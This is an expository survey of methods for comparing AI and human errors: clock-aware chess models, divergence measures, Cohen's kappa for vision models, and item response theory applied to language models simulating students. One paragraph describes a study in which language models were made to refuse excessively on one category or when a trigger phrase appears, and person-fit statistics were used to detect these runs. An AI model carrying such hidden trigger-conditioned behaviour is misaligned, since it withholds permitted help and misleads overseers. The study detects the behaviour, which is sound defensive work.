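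A faithful imitation of human players must be calibrated, but a model can easily be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose 90% of players find the best move in one position and 20% find it in another. A model that predicts 55% for both is perfectly calibrated across the two positions, yet it predicts far too many errors in the easy position and far too few in the hard one. Log loss detects this problem. If each position has only one alternative to the best move, the model's average log loss is 0.69, compared with 0.41 for the true probabilities.

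### Errors when the clock runs down

A chess model that doesn't account for remaining time has the same weakness, since it learns one average for players with plenty of time and players with almost none. To see the effect, researchers can sample a move from the model in each position, grade it and the human move with the same engine, and plot both sets of grades against remaining time or rating. If the model is faithful, its curve will match the human curve.

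Plotting both average centipawn loss and the blunder rate helps, because an average loss of 60 centipawns can come from many small inaccuracies or from one move in ten that loses 600. The moves must also come from sampled play.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, from November 2026, applies this method to clock information. The researchers trained two models with Maia-3's medium-sized design on the same 1.8 billion Lichess positions and for the same number of steps. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of the last eight half-moves, while the other received constant zeros instead. The test games came from May 2026, after the training period.

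People's average loss rose from 60 centipawns when they had more than half their time left to 136 when they had less than 5%. The clock-aware model stayed within a few centipawns of the human average however much time was left. With less than 5% left, its average loss was 1.4 centipawns above the human average, which is within the margin of error. The clock-blind model played too weakly when players had plenty of time and too strongly when they were short of it, with a loss 14.9 centipawns below the human average in the most hurried positions.

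Move-matching accuracy barely reflected this. The clock-aware model led by only 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points in the most hurried positions. Both models matched human moves more often in those positions than in unhurried ones, even though people played much worse in them.

Hurried positions might simply be harder, so the researchers also tested whether the clock itself made the difference. They took 183,426 positions in which the player really was short of time and changed only the clock information given to the model. These are the blunder rates in the most hurried positions:

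| Who chose the move | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| People | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model, real clock | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model, false comfortable clock | 9.0% |

Replacing the true clock reading with one that showed plenty of time, on the same boards, removed about a fifth of the clock-aware model's blunders. On another sample, the blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left. These results show that the model uses the clock, but they are weaker evidence of what people would do with more time, because the players never got extra time and the training games rarely include late positions with a full clock.

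The study does not state its blunder threshold, so these rates can be compared with one another but not with rates from other papers. Equal rates don't mean that the model and the players blundered in the same positions. The results on move quality come from one training run of each model, although three pairs of shorter runs reproduced the gain in accuracy.

### Why models under-predict blunders

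*Otter* reports that its model, which also receives the clock, systematically under-predicts blunders, and attributes this to their rarity in the training games.

That explanation fits top-choice play better than it fits the model's probabilities. Rarity alone shouldn't make the model underestimate a move, because log loss is lowest when a mistake that 2% of players make gets a probability of 2%. Otter's top choice matched 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100, but 86.1% of their moves were among its five most probable. So when its top choice was wrong, Otter often still ranked the person's move second to fifth.

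The clock study points to missing information as another cause. The clock-blind model blundered too rarely under time pressure, but its moves were too weak when players had time to think. The problem was more that it made errors in the wrong situations than that it made too few overall. A model with enough data and the right inputs need not under-predict blunders, as the clock-aware model's 11.4% shows.

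The size of the clock's effect on accuracy is less certain. In Otter's tests on slower rapid games, adding the previous moves raised accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%, and then adding the clock and time control raised it to 55.2%. This second gain of 2.4 points is three times the overall gain in the clock study, even though the clock should matter more in the faster games that study covered. The clock study's estimate is probably more reliable, because its two models had equal training and the gain persisted across repeated runs.

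### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Log loss becomes infinite as soon as a person makes a move that the model gave zero probability. It also requires the model's probabilities, and some programs supply only moves. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing two sets of frequencies, P and Q, with their average. If a move has frequency p in one set and q in the other, then m = (p + q)/2 and:

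JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The result is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It is also the same whichever set comes first, so it can compare a model with a person or two people with each other. Here are four agents in the example position, where people split 55%, 30% and 15%:

| Agent's move frequencies | Matches a person | Error rate | Divergence from people |
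|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% (top-choice play) | 55.0% | 0% | 0.27 |
| 90%, 7%, 3% | 52.1% | 10% | 0.12 |
| 55%, 15%, 30% | 39.3% | 45% | 0.04 |
| 55%, 30%, 15% (faithful sampled play) | 41.5% | 45% | 0 |

The third agent has the right error rate but makes the mistake that is rarer among humans twice as often as the common one. A blunder-rate curve would not show this. The divergence does, though the penalty is small.

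Few chess positions recur, so researchers have to pool different positions to estimate a person's move frequencies, and the estimates depend on how they pool them.

### A test on 16 champions

*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* pools positions to compare models with 16 champions of the 20th century, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. The method describes the board before and after each move with 2,304 numbers, compresses these to a point on a flat map, and divides the map into 225 cells. The divergence then measures how differently a player's moves and a model's moves are spread over the cells.

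The researchers tested Maia-2 at its highest rating setting, a version tuned to each player, and the tuned version with a search of 100 simulations per move.

| Source of moves | Move-matching accuracy | Divergence from the player |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 tuned to the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Tuned Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own moves in other games | – | 0.046 |

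Adding search made the model much worse at predicting the player's moves but brought its overall pattern of moves closer to the player's. The researchers conclude that accuracy alone is a poor measure of style. They also caution that smoothing by the search and the compression may explain part of the improvement.

The measure distinguishes individual players. The divergence between two sets of games by the same player was at most 0.069, while the divergence between different players was at least 0.101. Players from similar eras tended to be closer, so the measure may partly reflect the opening fashions of the time. The best model still did poorly on this measure, with an average divergence of 0.101, as large as that between the two most similar players in the group.

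A simpler explanation for the gain from search is that it may just have spread the moves out. Without search, the models used top-choice play, which narrows the range of moves and raises the divergence even when the probabilities are perfect, as in the first row of the earlier table. Sampling from the tuned model without search would test this explanation, but the study compares only single chosen moves.

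Because each cell pools many positions, a model can also easily score well by making the right kinds of moves in the wrong positions. The 19-point drop in accuracy suggests that this happened to some extent. Search lowered the original Maia models' accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and didn't lower Allie's at all. The study is good evidence that accuracy and pooled divergence can disagree, but weak evidence that search made the model play more like the champions.

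### Does matching the average match any person?

An agent that samples from a stratum's probabilities behaves like a different member of the stratum on every move. Given enough games, a model tuned to one player can predict that player's moves better than a model of the stratum can. McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, tuned a Maia model to each of 400 Lichess players, most of whom had played thousands of games. With 1,000 games per player, the tuned models predicted 49.7% of moves correctly, against 52.7% for the nearest standard Maia model. The tuned models did better with 5,000 games (55.0% against 53.2%) and with 40,000 (58.0% against 52.8%).

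Few people have played that much, but Tang and colleagues' Maia4All needs only about 20 games. It first tunes Maia-2 to a set of players with long records, giving each player a list of numbers in place of a rating category. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar players in this set, and a weighted average of their lists becomes the starting point for a short round of tuning. With 20 games, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 53.2% and perplexity fell from 4.53 to 4.30. Tuning Maia-2 directly on the same 20 games raised accuracy to only 51.9%.

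These small gains add up over many moves. Suppose a player's own model predicts 55% of their moves and another player's model predicts 50%. Over 100 games, or roughly 3,000 moves, the models would predict about 1,650 and 1,500 moves correctly, and chance would typically shift each total by only about 27. McIlroy-Young and colleagues used this difference to identify each player by finding the model that best predicted their moves. With 100 games from each of the 400 players, they identified the right player 98.3% of the time.

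The researchers identified 98.9% of the players from their mistakes alone, counting as a mistake any move that lowered the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. About 35% of all moves met this generous threshold. Like the earlier result, this one includes openings, which players tend to repeat. When the researchers used all types of move but left out the first 30 half-moves of each game, they identified only 55% of the players, still far above the 0.25% expected from guessing.

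They also tried to identify players from the centipawn losses of their moves alone, and succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. A player's particular mistakes are much more identifying than the sizes of their errors. An agent could therefore match a stratum's blunder rate and centipawn losses exactly without making the same mistakes as anyone in it.

Knowing who the player is improves predictions of any single move only slightly. Even with about 2,500 games from each person, Maia4All lowered perplexity only from 4.53 to 4.19. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation within the same person, who does not always repeat a choice when a position recurs. A stratum model represents a player nearly as well as a personal model does over one game, but over a hundred games the difference is large enough to distinguish almost any player from the average.

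## Error consistency: do machine and human fail on the same items?

Move matching and log loss suit models built to predict people. Most AI systems are built for other purposes and produce only answers, such as the name of an object in a picture or an option on an exam. To compare such a system with a person, researchers give both the same items, mark each answer right or wrong, and check whether the two miss the same ones more often than their accuracies alone would lead one to expect. The method works equally well for comparing two people or two machines.

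### Calculating Cohen's kappa

Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 questions right. Both are right on 60 questions, both are wrong on 20, and only one of them is right on the other 20. They agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, on 80% of the questions. Much of this agreement is unremarkable. Two unrelated agents with these accuracies would both be right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so they would agree on 58% of the questions by chance. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

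kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

Kappa is 1 when two agents fail on exactly the same items and 0 when their failures overlap as much as chance predicts. It is negative when they tend to fail on different items.

Researchers can compare an agent with a group by using the share of the group that got each item right in place of one person's results. In the ten-question test on which agents A, B and C all scored 7, A has a kappa of 0.43 with the group, B has −0.33 and C has 0.

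The human-human ceiling for kappa is the average kappa over all pairs of people. It is about 0.25 if each person in that group misses each question at the group's rate for that question, independently of the others. Agent A scores well above this ceiling because, like top-choice play in chess, it makes only the common mistakes, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name.

### The first comparison of people and neural networks

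*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced kappa to compare the errors of people and neural networks. It drew on the hearing researcher David Green's argument that a theory of perception should predict responses to single stimuli as well as averages. The data came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car or dog. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures.

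Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331 on these pictures. Kappa with people was 0.068 for ResNet-50, a widely used network, and 0.066 for CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the brain's visual system. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711 with each other.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably used different strategies to recognise objects. They also cautioned that shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one, since two sorting programs can produce identical output by different steps. Their scores are now out of date, because newer networks come much closer to people.

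### Why unequal accuracy limits kappa

Kappa corrects for the agreement that accuracy produces by chance, but it still depends on accuracy in another way. Suppose a person gets 70 of 100 questions right and a machine gets 95. Their errors overlap most if all five of the machine's errors fall among the person's 30. Even then they agree on only 75 questions. Chance agreement is 68%, so kappa is 0.07/0.32, or about 0.22. If a is the lower of two accuracies and b the higher:

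largest possible kappa = 2a(1 − b) / (a + b − 2ab)

For a person who is right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Machine's accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible kappa | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0 |

A perfect machine scores 0 against anyone. It agrees with the person exactly when the person is right, which is also what chance predicts.

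The main obstacle to using kappa across skill levels is that one cannot tell from a low score alone whether the machine errs in unhuman ways or simply seldom errs. A machine that is much stronger than a group of novices will have a low kappa with them even if each of its rare errors is one that novices make.

### Kappa as a share of copied answers

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found a simple interpretation of kappa for agents of equal accuracy. Imagine that the second agent copies the first agent's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the items and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy. If e is the chance agreement, the two agree on all the copied items and on a share e of the others:

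observed agreement = c + (1 − c)e

kappa = [c + (1 − c)e − e] / (1 − e) = c

The kappa of 0.52 in the first example means that the errors overlap as much as if one agent had copied the other's result on 52 of the 100 questions, though it doesn't imply that either agent did.

When the accuracies differ, the copied share has to be multiplied by a factor that depends on both. With h for the person's accuracy and m for the machine's:

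kappa = c × 2h(1 − h) / (h + m − 2hm)

If people are right 75% of the time and the machine 90%, kappa overstates the copied share by a quarter. If people are right exactly half the time, kappa equals the copied share, whatever the machine's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore advise researchers to choose items that people get right about half the time.

This advice makes kappa easier to interpret, but it doesn't remove the limit. If a machine is right 95% of the time and a person is right half the time, the machine can have copied at most 10% of its results from the person, so kappa cannot exceed 0.10. The same paper recommends aiming for about 75% accuracy, which suits human participants better, and never going above 90%. An experimenter can't fully follow both recommendations.

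### How many items a comparison needs

Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of agents with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that, even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2. That is about as large as the gap between people and machines in Model-vs-Human, a widely used benchmark from 2021. They suggest using at least 1,000 items per agent.

They then resampled the data behind that benchmark, which covers 52 networks and 17 sets of altered pictures, most of them seen by four to six people. People still agreed with one another more than the networks agreed with people, which was the benchmark's main conclusion. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The resampled rankings had an average correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 with the published one, so about 94% of pairs of networks kept their order.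 The ranking separates good networks from poor ones but cannot determine which of two closely ranked networks is better. On Brain-Score, another benchmark that uses these human data, any of the top ten networks could have ranked second.

In a small sample, a very accurate agent may happen to make no errors, which sets kappa to 0 and pulls the estimate down.

### Making a network see less

The best recent scores on Model-vs-Human came from making a network less accurate. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned web images. Imagen, an image generator that other researchers had used as a classifier, held the previous record.

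| Agent | Kappa with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter trained to raise kappa | 0.38 | 73% |

Blurring lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which by itself allows a higher kappa, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Imagen had almost the same accuracy and a lower kappa. The people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, too briefly to pick up much fine detail, and blurring removes the same detail from what the network sees. Wolff and colleagues got almost the same kappa, 0.365, with a filter based directly on measurements of human sensitivity to detail and not fitted to the benchmark. The 0.38 figure is less trustworthy because they trained the filter behind it on the benchmark's own pictures and human answers.

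As with chess models and the clock, the machine's errors became more humanlike when researchers gave it the conditions under which people had made theirs.

Wolff and colleagues also calculated the highest kappa that any agent could reach on this benchmark. This maximum is 0.674 at an accuracy of 67%, and the highest possible kappa falls to 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. They calculated it by fixing the number of right answers and assigning them to the pictures that people most often got right, adjusting for differences in the people's accuracy. The best possible agent is a kind of majority vote, which is why it can score well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another.

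### Silhouettes and 45 models

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 vision models, from small image classifiers to large commercial systems, on 80 black silhouettes of objects. The models chose one of 16 names for each silhouette. Ten people had classified the same silhouettes in an earlier study. Their average accuracy was 71.9%, and the human-human ceiling was 0.489.

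Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those reached the ceiling: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling. Accuracy predicted kappa poorly. SigLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, was right on 84% of the silhouettes and had a kappa of 0.365, while the similar but older CLIP was right on 75% and had a kappa of 0.453.

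Accuracy limits how high kappa can be, so the paper's explanation that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary is wrong in general. The error matters little here, because even the most accurate model, at 85%, could in principle have had a kappa of about 0.62 with a person of average accuracy. Differences in accuracy therefore don't explain why so many models fell short.

Eighty images support the broad pattern but not the details. If 400 items give an interval about 0.2 wide, 80 items give one of roughly 0.4, though averaging over ten people narrows it somewhat. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling, and Athreya and Malladi describe its result as parity with people, not superiority. Picking the best of 45 noisy scores also favours models that scored high by chance. The two later versions, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, scored only 0.329 and 0.389. The count of 34 is also approximate,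 because only about a dozen of those models have an accuracy interval wholly above the human average.

The sample of ten observers is also small. Kappa between pairs of observers ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so the ceiling is an average over people who differed widely. When each person was compared with the other nine as a group, the highest score was 0.616. The best model is therefore within the human range, but another ten people might have set a noticeably different ceiling.

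### Better than people, but less like them?

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on pictures with six artificial distortions unlikely to appear in any training data. One distortion replaced each part of the picture with small tiles cut from other photographs. Nineteen students each classified 600 pictures, seeing each for 2.5 seconds. On most distortions, the best models matched or beat the best student.

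Kappa between models and people ranged from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had for older and weaker models. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become better at recognising distorted objects without becoming more humanlike, and suggest that the models now use cues that people don't.

These kappas are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true. Only one person classified each picture, so there is no human-human kappa to compare them with, and 0.4 might be close to what two people would reach. On three of the distortions, the best model was also far more accurate than the best person, which lowers the largest possible kappa.

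### Decision-variable correlation

Kappa also depends on how readily an agent gives each answer. Two doctors can rank a set of scans in the same order from least to most suspicious and still have a low kappa if one of them diagnoses cancer much more readily. That doctor's errors are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly missed cancers, so they fail on different scans.

Decision-variable correlation compares the underlying judgements instead. It assumes that each choice between two answers comes from a number for how strongly the observer leans towards one of them. It then correlates two observers' numbers across items that have the same true answer, which would give the two doctors a score of 1.

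In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) applied this method to neural recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 pictures of objects in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as boats and cars, they found the combination of neural signals that best separated the two. They used a picture's value on this combination as the animal's lean toward one category or the other. They did the same with the internal activity of 43 networks and corrected the correlations for measurement noise.

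The two monkeys had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, while the networks averaged 0.29 with the monkeys. Networks that scored higher on a standard photograph test resembled the monkeys less. Networks trained on larger collections of pictures had an even lower correlation, at 0.24. In contrast, studies using kappa had found that such networks erred more like people.

Qian and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to kappa. When they re-examined the line drawings used by Geirhos and colleagues, kappa was low wherever the person's and the network's accuracies differed widely. They also found that the 2020 method for turning a network's detailed labels into 16 categories made the networks favour the same few answers, which inflated their agreement with one another.

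This correlation is useful for comparisons across skill levels because accuracy doesn't limit it. A machine that makes no errors still leans more strongly towards the right answer on some items than on others, and a novice may be unsure about the items where the machine leans least. But the 2025 results come from the brains of monkeys that were only looking at pictures. An earlier method estimates the correlation from choices alone, but works only for tasks with two possible answers. The measure also ignores any bias towards one answer, which is sometimes the error that matters. A hospital, for example, would care whether a machine raises too many false alarms or misses too many cancers.

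### Agreement on the same wrong answer

If a person mistakes the silhouette of a bear for a dog and a machine mistakes it for a truck, kappa counts this as agreement because both are wrong. Researchers have to compare the specific answers to learn whether the person and the machine make the same mistake.

One way is to look only at the items that the machine and the human both got wrong, as Xu and Bikakis do with misclassification agreement. The first example had 20 such questions. Suppose each had three wrong options, and the machine and the human chose the same one on 12 of the questions, or 60%. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, they would have agreed about 33% of the time. Now suppose that on each question, 80% of the people who err choose the same wrong option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two people who both err would then agree 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²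 = 66% of the time, only slightly more often than the machine and the human did.

The difference in accuracy doesn't limit the score on this measure, because a machine that makes few errors can still make each of them as a person would. But it does reduce the amount of data. If a machine is right on 95 of 100 questions, it and the person can both be wrong on at most five, and those five may not be typical of the person's errors.

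Another way is to apply kappa to all the answers, right and wrong. *EgoToM* (2025), a test of how well models infer people's goals, beliefs and next actions from first-person video, calls this choice consistency and distinguishes it from error consistency. Two accurate agents give mostly the same right answers, so the chance correction again has to account for accuracy. Klein and colleagues describe a variant by Goel and colleagues that does this.

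Athreya and Malladi use a simpler figure, the share of silhouettes on which a model gives the most common human answer, whether or not it is right. GPT-5.4 was right on 62 of the 80 silhouettes and gave the most common human answer on 64, so it made the usual human mistake on at least two. SigLIP was right on 67 and gave the most common human answer on 60, so it was right on at least seven where the most common human answer was wrong. These numbers are small, but they can reveal shared wrong answers, which kappa can't. Shared wrong answers matter for human review because reviewers may overlook mistakes they would have made too.

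### Adapting kappa to skill levels

None of these figures is specific to a particular skill level. The ten people in the silhouette study had accuracies from 59% to 84%, and two people at those extremes cannot have a kappa above 0.43. Pairs with such different accuracies lower the human-human ceiling, which makes it easier for a model to reach. A group of people with similar ability would probably have a ceiling above 0.489, and fewer than four models might have reached it.

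Researchers should therefore compute kappa separately within each skill level, both for pairs of people and for the machine paired with each person. They should assign people to levels using a different test or an existing rating, because if they use scores on the same items, lucky guesses will put some people in the wrong level.

The machine's accuracy should also match that of the stratum, but adding random errors to a strong machine is a poor way to match it because they lower kappa. In the earlier example, a machine with 95% accuracy that erred only on items the person also got wrong had a kappa of 0.22. If random errors reduce its accuracy to the person's 70%, kappa falls to about 0.12. Dividing kappa by its largest possible value isn't a good substitute for matching accuracy, because it also magnifies the uncertainty. When the largest possible value is 0.22, an uncertainty of 0.05 in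 kappa becomes 0.23. The machine has to be weaker for a reason that also affects people, such as less time, less visible detail or training on the answers of weaker people.

Researchers can also select people whose scores match the machine's. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) did this for a test in which people judge a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes. The researchers drew 500 samples of 200 people from a pool of 9,295, so that each sample's scores had the same average and spread as GPT-4o's over repeated attempts. GPT-4o's errors were still much more consistent across attempts than the matched people's errors were across people, so the difference didn't come from accuracy. The study compared how varied the errors were, but the same sampling would work for kappa.

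Even with these precautions, a machine's kappa should not be read like the move-matching curves for chess. A chess model that predicts 1500-rated players better than weaker or stronger ones has learned something about players at that level, but kappa can peak at the right level simply because the machine's error rate matches that of people there. Suppose everyone finds the questions hard in the same order, and each person fails only the hardest ones. A machine that does the same and is right 70% of the time will have a kappa of 0.60 with people who are right 50% of the time, 1 with people at 70% and 0.41 with people at 90%, even though it has learned nothing about any level except how many errors to make. A useful control is a simulated agent that uses only the general difficulty of each question and the ability of the stratum, both of which can be estimated with item response theory, a statistical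 method from exam research. A machine that beats this control has captured something specific to how people at that level err.

None of these studies takes all these steps. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) comes closest, because it reports kappa within and between age groups. The study showed pictures to 146 children and adolescents and nine adults, and compared children aged 4 to 6, children aged 7 to 9, adults and five networks. On pictures with added visual noise, kappa averaged 0.361 between people from different age groups and 0.127 between people and networks. Kappa was highest between people in the same age group.

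Age is only a rough stand-in for skill, and Huber and colleagues did not match accuracies. The youngest children made more errors than adults, partly because they did poorly on a few categories. For example, they recognised 36% of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97%. Pairs of people of the same age would therefore have had higher kappas than pairs of different ages, even if age had no other effect on which pictures they found hard. Each experiment also had only three adults, and some pairs of people had as few as 20 pictures in common.

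A full test with 1,000 items, five strata and ten people in each stratum would need 50,000 human answers, more than four times as many as LAION-C collected. Chess games could supply some of these answers, because thousands of players have reached the same common endgame positions. The same players would not have to face every position, since the group version of kappa requires only the share of each stratum that chose a correct move in each one.

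## Exams, student mistakes and professional judgement

Outside chess, people rarely have a precise rating, and no engine grades each of their decisions. Exams are the closest equivalent, because many people answer the same questions, examiners fix the right answers in advance, and statisticians can use the results to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty.

### Item response theory

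Test designers use item response theory to place people and questions on a single scale. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, a person of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A person of ability 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, since e^(−1) is 0.368 and 1/1.368 is 0.73. Their chance is 50% on a question of difficulty 1 and 27% at difficulty 2. This is Elo's formula in different units, with the question in place of the opponent. One unit of ability equals about 174 rating points.

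A program estimates the abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that make the recorded answers most probable. More complex versions of the model add a number for how sharply a question separates strong from weak students and another for guessing. If a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, the 27% chance becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.27, or 45%.

The method provides a substitute for the rating but not for the engine, because it treats all wrong answers alike, whether they are slips or serious misunderstandings.

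### Person fit

Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern of right and wrong answers is for someone of a given ability. Suppose a test has four questions, with difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and two students each get two right. Their estimated ability is 0, which gives them chances of 88%, 73%, 27% and 12% on the four questions. The first student solves the two easy questions and misses the two hard ones:

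0.88 × 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.41

The second misses both easy questions and solves both hard ones:

0.12 × 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.12 = 0.001

A widely used statistic, l_z, takes the logarithm of this probability, subtracts its expected value at that ability and divides by its standard deviation. l_z is 0.9 for the first student and −4.5 for the second. In human testing, a strongly negative value can be a sign of cheating or careless answering.

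To apply this to an AI system, researchers would estimate the question difficulties from the answers of people in one skill stratum, find the ability that corresponds to the system's score, and calculate l_z for the system's answers. A very low value would mean that hardly anyone with that score makes the same pattern of errors. Agent B in the opening example, which missed the three easiest of ten questions, would fail this check. Like kappa, l_z provides little information when a system makes few errors.

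In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied l_z to language models, using difficulties estimated from other models' answers. Their test had 196 harmful requests that a model should refuse. They told some models to be as cautious as possible, but only on one category of request or when a trigger phrase appeared. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, l_z caught at least 80% of these altered runs. The statistic can therefore detect an odd pattern of answers even when the overall score is plausible. Testing whether a pattern is humanlike would require difficulties estimated from people's answers.

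Answers can also be too regular, since even good students sometimes miss easy questions. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found this fault when a language model answered questionnaires as many different people. The study used infit, which compares the scatter in answers to an item with the scatter a statistical model predicts, and should be near 1. Infit ranged from 0.80 to 1.27 for people, but from 0.45 to 0.68 for the language model on 12 of the 14 items. When the language model answered repeatedly as the same person, its answers had only about a third of the expected variance.

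### Do models and students find the same questions hard?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, gave 18 open models 1,053 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American pupils and from Cambridge English reading tests. They compared the probability a model gave to the right answer with the share of test-takers who chose it. The correlation was highest on one level of the Cambridge tests, at 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model, and was weaker and less consistent elsewhere. A related analysis showed that on some history questions for fourth-graders, several models were more confident where pupils did worse.

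Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as examinees and fitted the one-parameter formula to their answers on four exams. The rank correlation between the resulting question difficulties and those for students was only 0.13 on the US medical licensing exam and 0.39 on mathematics questions from the SAT, a college admissions test.

Much of this mismatch arises because the questions were too easy for the models. Of the licensing questions in the hardest third for medical students, 70% were solved by over 90% of the models. When nearly every examinee solves two questions, we cannot tell from the results which is harder. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence about which questions the models would get wrong on a more demanding exam.

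Asking the models to estimate difficulty, instead of measuring it from their errors, gave an average correlation of 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports a similar result on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 was the most accurate and the newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard the questions were.

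Simulating a whole class has worked much better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 mathematics questions from the same American assessment, which publishes the share of pupils who answered each one correctly. They had open models play 300 pupils, each with a grade, one of four official skill levels and, in the best version, a first name. With an ensemble of three models from Google's Gemma family, the simulated and real shares of correct answers had correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. Asking models directly what share of pupils would succeed gave correlations near zero.

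The study concludes that models weaker at mathematics simulate pupils better, but its figures support this only loosely. Gemma-3-27b and Llama-3-8b solved almost the same share of the questions (83% and 81%), but Gemma's correlations were above 0.70 and Llama's were about 0.43. The model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical strength.

### Playing a weak student

A high correlation shows that a simulated class ranks the questions properly, but the class could still answer far too many correctly. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) distinguishes two such faults: an average score at the wrong level and too little spread between simulated examinees. The ranking can remain partly correct despite both.

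Li and colleagues tested the level directly by telling their models to answer as weak, average or strong students. Accuracy on the medical licensing questions barely moved:

| Model | No role | Weak student | Average student | Strong student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 77.5% | 72.0% | 76.3% | 76.8% |

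GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher when playing a weak student than when given no role. Only Llama 2, the weakest of the three models, scored noticeably lower in the student role.

In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the simulated pupils' ability did rise with each of the four skill levels. The prompts may explain the contrast. Acquaye and colleagues described what pupils at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to infer what a weak student is like. Most of the models in the medical table were also much stronger than the Gemma models, so they had more knowledge to suppress when simulating a weak student.

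### Choosing the students' wrong answers

Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option questions in six subjects, each answered by at least 50 students. They did not ask the models to play a role, and they analysed only the questions each model got wrong. When the models chose a letter from A to D, between 49% and 59% of their errors matched the students' most common wrong answer. Choosing a wrong answer at random would match it 33% of the time. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, made four times as many errors as the largest, but 52% of its errors matched the most common wrong answer, compared with 59% for the largest.

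For comparison, the paper's own illustration has 30% of students choosing one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so a student who errs on that question picks the most common wrong option 30/65, or 46%, of the time. If real questions are similar, the models chose the most common wrong option at least as often as students do when they err. This would be expected of a program that always takes its most probable answer, as in top-choice play. When the researchers scored the text of each option separately, the share of the models' errors that fell on the most common wrong option dropped to between 39% and 44%.

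Role-playing did not help models predict which wrong answers pupils would choose, although a simulated class can predict how many pupils will fail a question. Among Acquaye and colleagues' simulated pupils, the most popular wrong answer matched that of real pupils on only 31% to 47% of questions. Chance is 33%, because only three of the four options are wrong, so the poorest models did no better than guessing. The paper puts chance at 25% and describes the results as modestly above it.

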